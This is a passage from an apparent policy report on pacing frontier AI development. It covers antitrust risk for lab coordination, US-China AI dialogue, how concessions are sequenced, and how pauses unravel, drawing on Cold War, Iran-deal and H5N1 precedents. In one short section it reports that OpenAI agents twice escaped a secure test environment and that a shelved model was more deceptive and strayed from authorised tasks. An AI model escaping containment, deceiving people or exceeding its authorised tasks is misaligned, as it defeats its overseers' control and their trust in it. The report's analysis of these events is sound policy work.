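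The complaint alleges that the essay was an offer and that the replies accepted it. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations between companies. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The complaint uses Amodei's request as evidence that the companies recognised the legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

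Building rivals' confidence conflicts with avoiding legal liability. Rivals would learn a lot from a statement such as "we will train no model above this size until March if you do the same", but it would also look very much like an offer to collude. A remark that the direction is correct is legally safer because it commits the speaker to little. Companies that follow their lawyers' advice will therefore tend to send the signals that reassure their rivals least.

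Good intentions may not help the AI companies in court. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that competitive bidding among engineers would endanger public safety. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. The companies could respond that a shared opinion is not an agreement, or that common safety standards make their products better.

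An antitrust waiver would let companies discuss dates, limits on training and ways to check each other without risking triple damages. The Defense Production Act provides a precedent. Under it, companies can get an antitrust defence for agreements that the government sponsors, and in 2020 federal officials used it to let firms coordinate the supply of medical equipment. Amodei suggested that officials would not need to take part in the talks, but their presence would make it harder for companies to use safety as a pretext for dividing up the market.

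Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' argument that a private agreement to progress more slowly than competition would require makes subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs do not oppose requesting an antitrust exemption or lobbying for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also objects to leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. That is a reasonable objection to an unsupervised exemption, but it does not follow that companies can coordinate safely without any exemption. Political support is lacking in any case, since President Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

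No court has yet decided whether the companies made an agreement. The first test is usually a motion to dismiss, where a judge decides whether the alleged facts, if true, would plausibly amount to an agreement. To win damages, the subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. An obvious defence is that the companies did not slow down, but evidence for this would also show their rivals that the September statements meant little.

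### Whether anyone slowed down

OpenAI did hold back in late September. After its agents had escaped from a secure test environment for a second time, it said it was pausing training again, Fortune reported. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

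Shelving a finished model is costly, but a company with no interest in a slower race might also do it, because customers do not want a model that deceives them. OpenAI released the shelved model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. If so, the requirements delayed GPT-6.2 Astra by weeks, and there is no sign that OpenAI made the delay depend on what its rivals did.

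Other companies kept releasing models rapidly. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month.

Releases are a poor measure of the pace of research. Suppose a company takes nine months to train, test and release a model. If it halved its research effort in September, it could keep releasing models on schedule until the following June. It could even appear to speed up by releasing several versions of one underlying system. Conversely, a company could hold back its products while using its best models internally to build the next ones. It would appear to have slowed down, but the computers freed by serving fewer customers could speed up its research.

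More direct evidence points towards acceleration. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been up to a year earlier. In an interview published at the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). Much of the work behind these judgements predates the September statements, so some company could have slowed a little since then, but there is no good evidence that the industry has.

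The companies have done more to prepare for pacing. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted outside evaluators, as they promised. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would require developers to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following this framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them. He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

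Critics want more than that. The 18 November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (November 2026). Its signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

Amodei's essay from the same month addresses the substance of their charge, that Anthropic is racing to build the self-improving AI it warns against. He writes that the company's strategy is to show that responsible practices are possible and make rivals compete to adopt them, not to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead accelerates the field.

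In Fearon's terms, the statement was an attempt to penalise Anthropic for dropping its pause commitment in February. Promises tie a company's hands only if someone imposes such a penalty, and Anthropic's reputation mattered especially then because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the criticism could also lead other companies to avoid making promises, since a developer that has never offered to pause cannot be caught breaking its word. A fairer penalty would fall on every company that kept racing, whatever it had said beforehand, but only a government could impose one.

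### Messages in a crisis

Governments have to send believable signals too, and in an emergency even a sincere one may arrive too late. During the Cuban missile crisis, Nikita Khrushchev wrote to John F. Kennedy on 26 October 1962, offering to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. American officials took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode the letter. The next morning, before they had answered, Moscow radio broadcast a second message demanding that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers could not tell whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or lost control of his government.

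Kennedy publicly accepted the first offer and privately agreed to the second demand. On 28 October Khrushchev announced on the radio that he would withdraw the missiles, partly because this was faster than sending a letter. Because the announcement was public, it also made it harder for him to back out. Kennedy's promise about Turkey stayed secret, so the public could not have punished him for breaking it.

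The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, and it opened on 30 August. It carried typed messages, so each side could translate the other's words carefully. Operators tested it every hour, which showed that it worked and kept routine traffic from looking like an alarm.

The hotline let each side explain actions that the other might misread, though it did not make either side more trustworthy. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to investigate and were not joining the war. Johnson gave up nothing by sending a typed message, but it was useful because neither government wanted to fight the other by accident. The Soviet Union could also watch what the aircraft did next.

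### The United States and China

China and the United States began to build something similar for AI in 2026. Their officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), citing China's commerce ministry, reports that the two countries held the first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks in September 2026. Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents.

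The official accounts broadly agree but use different terms. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both countries would refer to AI as "Super Intelligence", but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still used "artificial intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though the summit produced no major breakthrough.

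The United States has described some of what it wants from the talks. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents. Sharing methods involves little sacrifice and could help both countries, but does not require either to slow down.

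The incident channel still lacks some of the features that made the hotline useful. When the leaders agreed to it, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

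Those details matter because a government may be reluctant to use the channel. A government that reports that a model has escaped its developer's control admits a failure and may reveal how capable the model is. If it hopes to contain the problem quietly, it has reason to wait, but the model may spread across borders within hours. An agreed list of incidents that each side must report would make alerts routine and less embarrassing, and a failure to report easier to recognise as a breach.

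A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel that either government can refuse to answer in protest may fail when relations are worst. Regular tests, like those on the hotline, could at least confirm that trained staff were on duty at both ends.

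The November round of the dialogue was still due on 17 November, and it is unclear whether it took place as a separate meeting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, discussed superintelligence and agreed on "minimum guardrails". That is a weak source for such a broad claim, and the phrase could mean almost anything.

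The evidence of an understanding about weapons is better. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026, from Reuters). The agreement he described goes further than Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, which affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

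Talk may be enough for part of this, because neither government wants a machine to start a war by mistake. But the temptation to cheat grows if automated weapons react faster than those that wait for a human, since a commander may then fear losing by keeping the promise. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Without a definition of a "major" action or of human involvement, neither can easily accuse the other of breaking it. Verification would also be hard, because an inspector cannot tell from the outside whether a drone's software waits for permission.

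On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department sent the opposite signal by further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding. The two policies are compatible, since rivals can compete over chips and still avoid an accidental war. But American companies lose sales under the restrictions, so China has reason to treat them as stronger evidence of American intentions than a promise that costs nothing. The restrictions also make it harder to persuade Beijing that a proposal to slow down together is not just another way to keep China behind.

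## Sequencing: who moves first and in what order

Two governments that believe each other's promises still have to decide who acts first. The first to act gives something up before getting anything in return, as Ukraine did when it sent its nuclear warheads to Russia. Sequencing is the order in which parties take the steps of an agreement, and it determines how much each can lose before the agreement is fully carried out.

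### Dividing an exchange

Suppose A and B each own something worth 100 to its owner and 150 to the other party. A complete exchange leaves each of them 50 better off. If A hands over everything first, B can give nothing back. B then gains 150 instead of 50, and A loses 100.

Now suppose they divide the exchange into ten rounds. In each, A hands over a tenth and B replies with a tenth, so with each step the giver loses 10 and the receiver gains 15. A is never more than one step ahead, so it can never lose more than 10 overall. From the fourth round on, A has gained enough to come out ahead even if B stops replying. B also has a reason to continue. If it stopped after A's second step, it would save 10 but give up a gain of 5 in each of the eight remaining rounds. Schelling recommended this approach in *The Strategy of Conflict* because each side can test the other's good faith while risking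 little.

After A's tenth step, B has nothing more to gain, so it does better by keeping its last 10. A can foresee this, so it will not take the tenth step. B then has no reason to reply in the ninth round, so A will not take the ninth step either. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round, and the exchange never starts.

Small steps make this problem cheaper to solve. Suppose B also wants to trade with A in future, and would lose 12 if it broke off now. It will then make the last reply, because saving 10 is not worth losing 12. The same 12 would not protect steps of 20, let alone a single concession of 100. If later dealings are worth V to B, an exchange in n equal steps can hold as long as

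100/n ≤ V

A third party can also hold both sides' final steps and release them together, as a lawyer does with the money and the deeds in a house sale.

The method needs steps of roughly equal importance. In Schelling's missile example, where a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, the cut that takes it below 100 matters more than all the earlier ones. The method is also slow, because each side has to check the other's last step before taking its own. If each check took 12 weeks, as METR's assessment of Anthropic did, ten rounds between two AI developers (twenty steps) would last more than four and a half years.

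### Osgood's plan

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT), a way to begin such an exchange without negotiating first. One side announces a concession, carries it out and invites the other to reciprocate. The Belfer Center explains that each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country that takes it. That country can take a riskier step if its rival reciprocates, and loses little if it does not.

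John F. Kennedy did something similar on 10 June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Within two months, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. Bidgood credits both Kennedy and George H. W. Bush with using Osgood's approach, and notes that Kennedy's papers list a copy of Osgood's book that someone in Michigan had sent in. The listing is thin evidence that the book influenced Kennedy.

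Bidgood also cites the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's objection that a rival that has returned several small favours may still cheat when the stakes are higher, and that nothing in Osgood's plan prevents this. In the example above, nine honest replies worth 10 each are weak evidence of what B would do with 100. Osgood's later version of the plan put more emphasis on protecting the side that moves first.

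### The withdrawals of 1991

Bush made a much larger offer on 27 September 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later. Most of their pledges concerned tactical nuclear weapons, which armies and navies would use on or near a battlefield.

| | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| **On land** | Withdraw and destroy all nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Do the same, and destroy nuclear mines |
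| **At sea** | Remove tactical weapons from surface ships and attack submarines | Do the same |
| **Bombers** | Take them off alert | Do the same |
| **Long-range missiles** | Take those already due for elimination off alert | Take 503 off alert |
| **Nuclear tests** | No pledge | Stop for a year |

The United States acted before it received a reply. Koch (2012), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, describes crews taxiing their bombers away from the alert areas at 11 American bases on 28 September. By that evening, for the first time in over 30 years, no US bomber was on alert. Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992, and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, responded the next day. Koch (2018), a later paper with the same title, notes that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest reduction the country had made in so short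 a time. By comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union had needed nine years to negotiate the treaty on long-range weapons that they signed in July 1991.

The speed of the reply suggests that a large first move can work, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Koch reports that Bush had telephoned Gorbachev before the speech and found him cautious but positive. Gorbachev had been urging many of the American measures for years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms*. The Soviet Union was also breaking up, and Sokov and Potter say in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that controlling its tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus was a chief concern in Moscow. Both governments were therefore giving up weapons they had come to see as a danger to themselves. A rival that still valued its weapons might have accepted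 the American withdrawal and kept its own.

Neither side had any right to inspect the other. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal ranged from about 12,000 to almost 22,000 weapons, so nobody could have confirmed the cuts even by counting what was left. The US State Department has since accused Russia of not keeping all its pledges. The United States could tolerate this uncertainty because it had little further use for the weapons it gave up. AI developers could not tolerate as much uncertainty about a pause, because each would be giving up work it considers extremely valuable.

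### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme used a more carefully designed sequence. Iran negotiated it with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. *Annex V* of the deal, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), divides the exchange into named days. The last two dates in the table are planned dates.

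| Day | Date | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| Finalisation Day | 14 July 2015 | The parties endorse the deal |
| Adoption Day | 18 October 2015 | The deal takes effect and the parties begin preparing |
| Implementation Day | 16 January 2016 | Inspectors confirm Iran's nuclear steps, and sanctions relief begins |
| Transition Day | 18 October 2023 | The EU lifts more sanctions, the United States seeks to repeal some of its own, and Iran seeks to ratify stricter inspection rules |
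| Termination Day | 18 October 2025 | The UN resolution behind the deal expires |

Transition Day could have come earlier if the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use.

Iran had to act first, but the other parties prepared their side of the exchange in advance. From Adoption Day, the EU and the United States drew up legal orders to lift sanctions, which would take effect only on Implementation Day. Iran meanwhile put centrifuges into storage, removed the core vessel of a reactor at Arak and made it unusable. On 16 January the IAEA reported that Iran had taken all the required steps. The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) records that UN sanctions ended as soon as the Security Council received that report. Because the exchange depended on the inspectors' confirmation, neither side had to trust the other to complete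 it.

The Iran nuclear deal left Iran exposed to an American reversal. Iran could not easily undo its work on the reactor, whereas the United States had mostly waived its sanctions rather than repealed them, so a president could restore them alone. Donald Trump announced that he would do so on 8 May 2018 (Davis Polk, *President Trump Withdraws from Iran Deal*, 2018). His memorandum ordered all the sanctions restored within 180 days (White House, *Ceasing United States Participation in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*).

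The memorandum objected that Iran's limits were temporary, and complained of its conduct in the region and its refusal to open military sites to inspectors. It also accused Iran of twice exceeding its limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors. The IAEA recorded the first breach in February 2016, when Iran held 130.9 tonnes, just above its limit of 130. A week later, Iran had shipped 20 tonnes abroad. The breach was so small and so quickly corrected that it does little to explain the withdrawal. The main American objections were to the deal's terms and to matters outside it, so better inspections would not have saved the deal.

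### The return of UN sanctions

The deal also gave its members a way, usually called snapback, to reverse UN sanctions relief. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) reproduces the resolution, which contains the rules.

1. A member of the deal notifies the Security Council of a serious breach.
2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on whether to continue the sanctions relief.
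3. If it does not pass a resolution to continue, the old sanctions return at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

This reverses the usual effect of a veto. Russia or China could normally block new sanctions, but here any permanent member could block the continued relief and so bring the sanctions back. The United States tried to do so in 2020, arguing in a letter to the United Nations (2020) that it had kept this right after leaving the deal. Most of the Council disagreed, and the attempt failed. A country is in a much better position to enforce an agreement if it has not already left it.

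Iran began exceeding its nuclear limits in 2019. By September 2025 it held 48 times the permitted amount of enriched uranium, according to a joint statement by France, Germany and Britain (E3, 2025). The snapback power was due to expire on 18 October and the procedure takes 30 days, so the Europeans had to start it by about 17 September.

In July the Europeans offered a single extension of the deadline for restoring sanctions if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. Iran did not accept, and they gave notice on 28 August. On 19 September only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to continue the sanctions relief, while nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned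 at 00:00 GMT on 28 September, 20 days before the power to restore them would have lapsed. The deadline gave the Europeans a reason to act while they were still negotiating, because if they had waited until late September to give notice, they would have lost their only means of restoring the sanctions without Russian or Chinese consent.

Iran's Mission to the UN argues that the resolution ended on its original timetable, and Russia and China agree. In their *Letter dated 20 November 2025*, the E3 reply that completing the procedure cancelled the expiry date. The resolution supports the E3 on that point because it provides that the expiry does not apply if the earlier sanctions have returned. The resolution does not settle whether the E3's notice was valid, which Russia and China also dispute.

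The dispute has weakened enforcement. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to keep a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions, according to *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), an Associated Press report in Gulf News. Even before the veto, the Council had never approved the panel's members. Inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium since Israel and the United States struck its nuclear sites in June 2025. Snapback restored the legal position of 2015, but not the small, monitored stockpile that the deal had achieved.

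### When allies start apart

When partners introduce similar rules months apart, companies in the country that moves first can lose sales before their foreign competitors face the same restrictions. The United States introduced controls on chip-making equipment on 7 October 2022. American manufacturers lost sales at once, and Lam Research expected this to cost it between $2 billion and $2.5 billion in 2023. Japan and the Netherlands, home to most of the other leading manufacturers, agreed in January 2023 to impose their own controls, which took effect on 23 July in Japan and 1 September in the Netherlands. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for machines that print circuits on chips, also had licences to keep shipping some restricted models until the end of the year.

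Chinese companies bought heavily during the gap. China imported nearly $5 billion of chip-making equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to customs data. Imports in the third quarter were 93% higher than a year earlier. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose even faster.

| Quarter | China's share of ASML's machine sales |
|---|---|
| January–March 2023 | 8% |
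| April–June 2023 | 24% |
| July–September 2023 | 46% |
| October–December 2023 | 39% |
| January–March 2024 | 49% |

Chinese buyers may have been stockpiling before the controls, but ASML said it was filling old orders. For years it had been able to deliver fewer than half the machines its Chinese customers ordered, and in 2023 customers elsewhere postponed deliveries, which freed machines for China. Many of these machines were for making older kinds of chip and needed no new licence. China's share also stayed high in early 2024, after the gap had closed, which suggests that buyers were not only trying to beat the deadline, though they may have kept buying because they feared further controls. The public figures do not separate restricted machines from the rest, so they cannot show how much the delay added to sales. It probably added something, since buyers had months of warning and a reason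 to order early.

Waiting for the allies until September 2023 might not have been better, because Chinese companies could have bought restricted American machines for another 11 months. The United States might have done better to agree on a common date in private first, although the Dutch and Japanese governments might not have agreed without an American example. Short notice before enforcement would also have helped. Most of the American rules took effect within two weeks of being announced, while Japan gave nearly four months' notice.

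The order of steps within a single rule matters too. The EU's AI Act was to impose duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. An amendment that took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Companies that had prepared on time had spent money on compliance earlier than their rivals. The EU could have avoided this by starting the duties a fixed period after the standards were finished.

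### Restraining one's own firms first

The United States could restrain its AI companies before China agrees to do the same. This would show that the rules are workable and could make a proposal for joint restraint look less like a trap. Richard Nixon set a precedent in November 1969, when he renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. Both countries signed a treaty banning them in 1972, but the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. As in 1991, the United States had lost little by going first, because its military saw little value in the weapons. Slowing its AI companies could be a much larger sacrifice.

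Gan, whose agreement game appeared earlier, also simulates what happens if a leading country restrains its own companies while a follower six months behind keeps racing. The results depend heavily on which rule the leader imposes. Two of the rules he tests make the leader's own AI safer but the world more dangerous.

The first rule sets a monthly risk ceiling. Developers must slow down just enough to keep each month's chance of catastrophe below a limit, and put the computing power this frees into safety research. The second rule makes developers use older models in their research, so that AI speeds up its own improvement less. If there were no follower, the ceiling would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the older-model rule would cut it to 68%. With the follower racing, both rules raise the global chance of catastrophe, from 80% to 97% under the ceiling and to 87% under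 the older-model rule.

Both rules slow the leader most in the second half of its path to the most advanced level in Gan's model, where three-quarters of the danger lies. At full speed, the leader takes about 15 months to cover the first half and only about three to cover the second. Slowing the leader there is badly timed because the follower, which has been learning about safety only half as fast, draws close when both have highly dangerous systems. Under the ceiling, the chance that the leader causes the catastrophe falls from 67% to 49%, but the chance that the follower does rises from 13% to 47%.

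Other rules do better. The table gives the global chance of catastrophe under two assumptions. The middle column uses Gan's usual assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries, perhaps by using its own systems for defence. The last column assumes that the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower finishes too.

| Rule for the leader, with the follower racing | First to finish ends the danger | Both run to completion |
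|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with more safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with all compute serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| Research with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The two pauses are equally long, but the one that funds safety research is far safer. With no foreign rival, the leader in Gan's model would do best to slow down severely and permanently, putting only 0.06% of its compute into capability research, which would cut its risk to 6%. But if a rival is racing, the same policy would let the rival overtake the leader after about 13.6 months. To be sure of staying ahead, the leader has to keep putting about 0.86% of its compute into capability research.

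The two rules do harm only under the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger, because delaying the leader then also delays safety. If both countries run to completion, the ceiling makes no difference and the older-model rule helps slightly, but almost every rule in the table still leaves the chance of catastrophe above 85%.

Gan also assumes that the follower races whatever the leader does, which rules out the main benefit of leading by example. Suppose instead that announcing the ceiling early had some chance of persuading the follower to join a 12-month pause by both countries, for which Gan estimates a 27% risk. If the attempt failed, the leader would keep the ceiling and face a 97% risk. With a chance of success of about 24%, the attempt would carry the same overall risk as a full-speed race, 80%. Nobody knows the real chance, and the events of 1969 and 1991 are little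 help in estimating it, because the United States gave up weapons it hardly wanted.

Sharing safety research could help even if the follower never slows down. When both countries run to completion, a 12-month pause by the leader alone leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe. This falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of what the leader learns about safety. The follower would have reason to adopt it, because a catastrophe would hurt it too. However, some safety research might also make the follower's systems more capable.

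The percentages deserve little trust because they start from a 75% chance of catastrophe that Gan took from the AI Futures Project. The result about timing is more useful. On Gan's assumptions, a country that goes first should slow down early, while its lead is intact and its systems are less dangerous, and use the time for safety work. It could follow Osgood by making the first step small and announcing when it will lapse if the rival does not respond. A full 12-month pause would be a poor first step because, by the end, the follower would have caught up and the leader would have no time left to respond.

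## Ending joint restraint

A pause with a known end date gives every party a reason to prepare for its end. A developer can hire staff, write code and build data centres without breaking the agreement, and whoever has prepared most will have a lead when the pause ends. Rivals who notice cannot easily tell whether the developer is preparing for the lawful end of the pause or for an early breach, so they hurry to prepare too. Japan's navy began designing the *Yamato*, one of the two largest battleships ever built, in 1934, while a treaty limited new battleships to little more than half that size. Construction began in 1937, the year after the treaty lapsed.

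### Reasoning back from the last day

Suppose two developers have the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the start of the report and agree to pause for three periods. In each period, both get 3 if they both hold back and 1 if they both advance. If only one advances, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0.

1. Nothing follows period 3, so nobody can punish a breach in it. Each developer does better by advancing, and both advance.
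2. In period 2, each knows that the other will advance in period 3 whatever happens now. Holding back earns no later reward, so both advance.
3. The same is true in period 1. The pause never begins, and each developer gets 3 in total instead of 9.

In the assurance game, a developer that trusts its rival gets 4 by holding back in the last period and only 3 by advancing, so joint restraint need not unravel from the end. But if the end date is known and a head start in the coming race is worth more than 1, a developer does better by advancing in period 3, even if its rival would hold back. Once both developers expect the race to begin in period 3, each has an incentive to advance in period 2 to get the head start.

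An uncertain end date weakens this reasoning. Let δ be the chance, after each period, that the pause continues for another, and suppose that a developer whose rival cheats advances from then on. Over the life of the pause, holding back is worth 3/(1 − δ) and cheating at the start is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if

δ ≥ 1/3

With δ at two-thirds, the pause still lasts three periods on average, but holding back is now worth 9 and cheating is worth 6. This result holds only if each developer discovers cheating within a period.

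Reputation also helps sustain the pause. Suppose each developer thinks there is a chance r that its rival is the kind that holds back until someone betrays it. A developer that plans to cheat can do so in period 2, earning 4 and then 1, or wait until period 3, earning 3 and then 1 + 3r on average. Waiting is better if r is above one-third, so the pause lasts for two of its three periods. In 1982 the economist David Kreps and colleagues showed that in a long game even a small r can preserve cooperation until near the end.

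The prospect of further dealings can deter cheating in the last period, as it can in the last step of an exchange, if those dealings are worth more to a developer than the 1 it gains by cheating a faithful rival. It would not deter cheating if a head start would decide the whole contest, because the winner would not need its rival's goodwill afterwards.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

In August 1958 Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear tests for a year from the start of talks on a test ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The White House had also considered nine months. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records the objection that a nine-month pause would make the United States seem to be stopping only until its next test series was ready. The talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union stopped testing a few days later.

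Time reported that Eisenhower overruled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission in 1959 to extend the halt in nuclear testing by two months, but he then let the extension expire. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) declared the United States free to test from the new year but promised to announce any resumption in advance. The halt continued for another 20 months with no end date and no inspectors.

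Both sides prepared for the end of joint restraint. According to *Memorandum of Conversation* (Goodby, 1961), Herbert Scoville of the CIA gave senior officials an estimate in November 1961 that Soviet scientists had worked hard on new designs since 1958, that logistical preparations had probably begun in the spring of 1961, and that the heavy build-up at the northern test site had probably begun in July.

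*An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), a history by a physicist who helped run the tests, reports that the United States had dismantled most of its test infrastructure. In 1961 officials quietly began preparing to resume testing, and they charged some tunnel work in Nevada to a programme for detecting underground explosions. The general in charge of the commission's weapons work warned that disclosure might suggest bad faith at the talks. In July, after reporters wrote about the tunnels, he said his guidance was to do nothing that the press could pick up. When the moratorium ended, nobody had authorised drilling vertical test shafts or bought all the necessary cable.

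Each government also had reason to think that the other might go first. American officials discussed resuming tests before the end of July. That month, as Ogle recounts, Nikita Khrushchev told the American negotiator John McCloy that his scientists were pressing him to test. He said he had cheered them up by telling them that the United States would resume testing, which would free them to try out their bomb.

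| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 August 1961 | Moscow announces that it will resume testing |
| 1 September | First Soviet test |
| 5 September | John F. Kennedy orders underground tests |
| 15 September | First American underground test |
| Early November | Soviet series ends, after 45 tests in 65 days by Ogle's count |
| 2 March 1962 | Kennedy announces tests in the atmosphere |
| 25 April 1962 | First American test in the atmosphere |

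The public had about a day's notice. American intelligence had learned of the announcement beforehand, according to the Department of State's *Editorial Note*, but not early enough to make up for months of Soviet preparation. The first American test came within two weeks because officials told the laboratories to put meeting the date ahead of getting good data. Tests in the atmosphere, which were necessary for the largest weapons, did not begin for nearly eight months. In Gan's AI example, by month 18 of a pause, a delay that long would use up the whole response window.

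The delay was bearable in 1961 because neither country could turn one test series into a decisive advantage. Kennedy explained his decision in a televised address, the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962). He said the Soviet tests had not in themselves brought superiority, but another series without an American response might. He promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium." He also rejected keeping laboratories on standby, because he said top scientists would not keep preparing an experiment that might never take place.

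Inspection alone would not have solved the problem. At the November meeting, the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, worried that a test ban would still let the Soviet Union prepare another series of tests, and the officials could think of nothing to add to the treaty that would prevent this. One suggested that the United States prepare as well. Seaborg thought this was not feasible, and Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, agreed that it would be hard to prepare for something a treaty forbade.

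The United States nevertheless adopted a version of that idea after the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, making readiness to resume them an official policy. Open readiness reduces what a rival can gain by preparing in secret, and the rival is less likely to mistake it for a breach. An AI agreement could likewise explicitly allow some preparations, such as hiring staff and rehearsing a restart. Allowing unlimited data centres would be riskier, since growth in compute shortens the response window.

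### The H5N1 pause, 2012–13

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. In late 2011, American government advisers reviewed papers by two teams that had made versions of the virus able to spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in research that could make the virus more transmissible in mammals.

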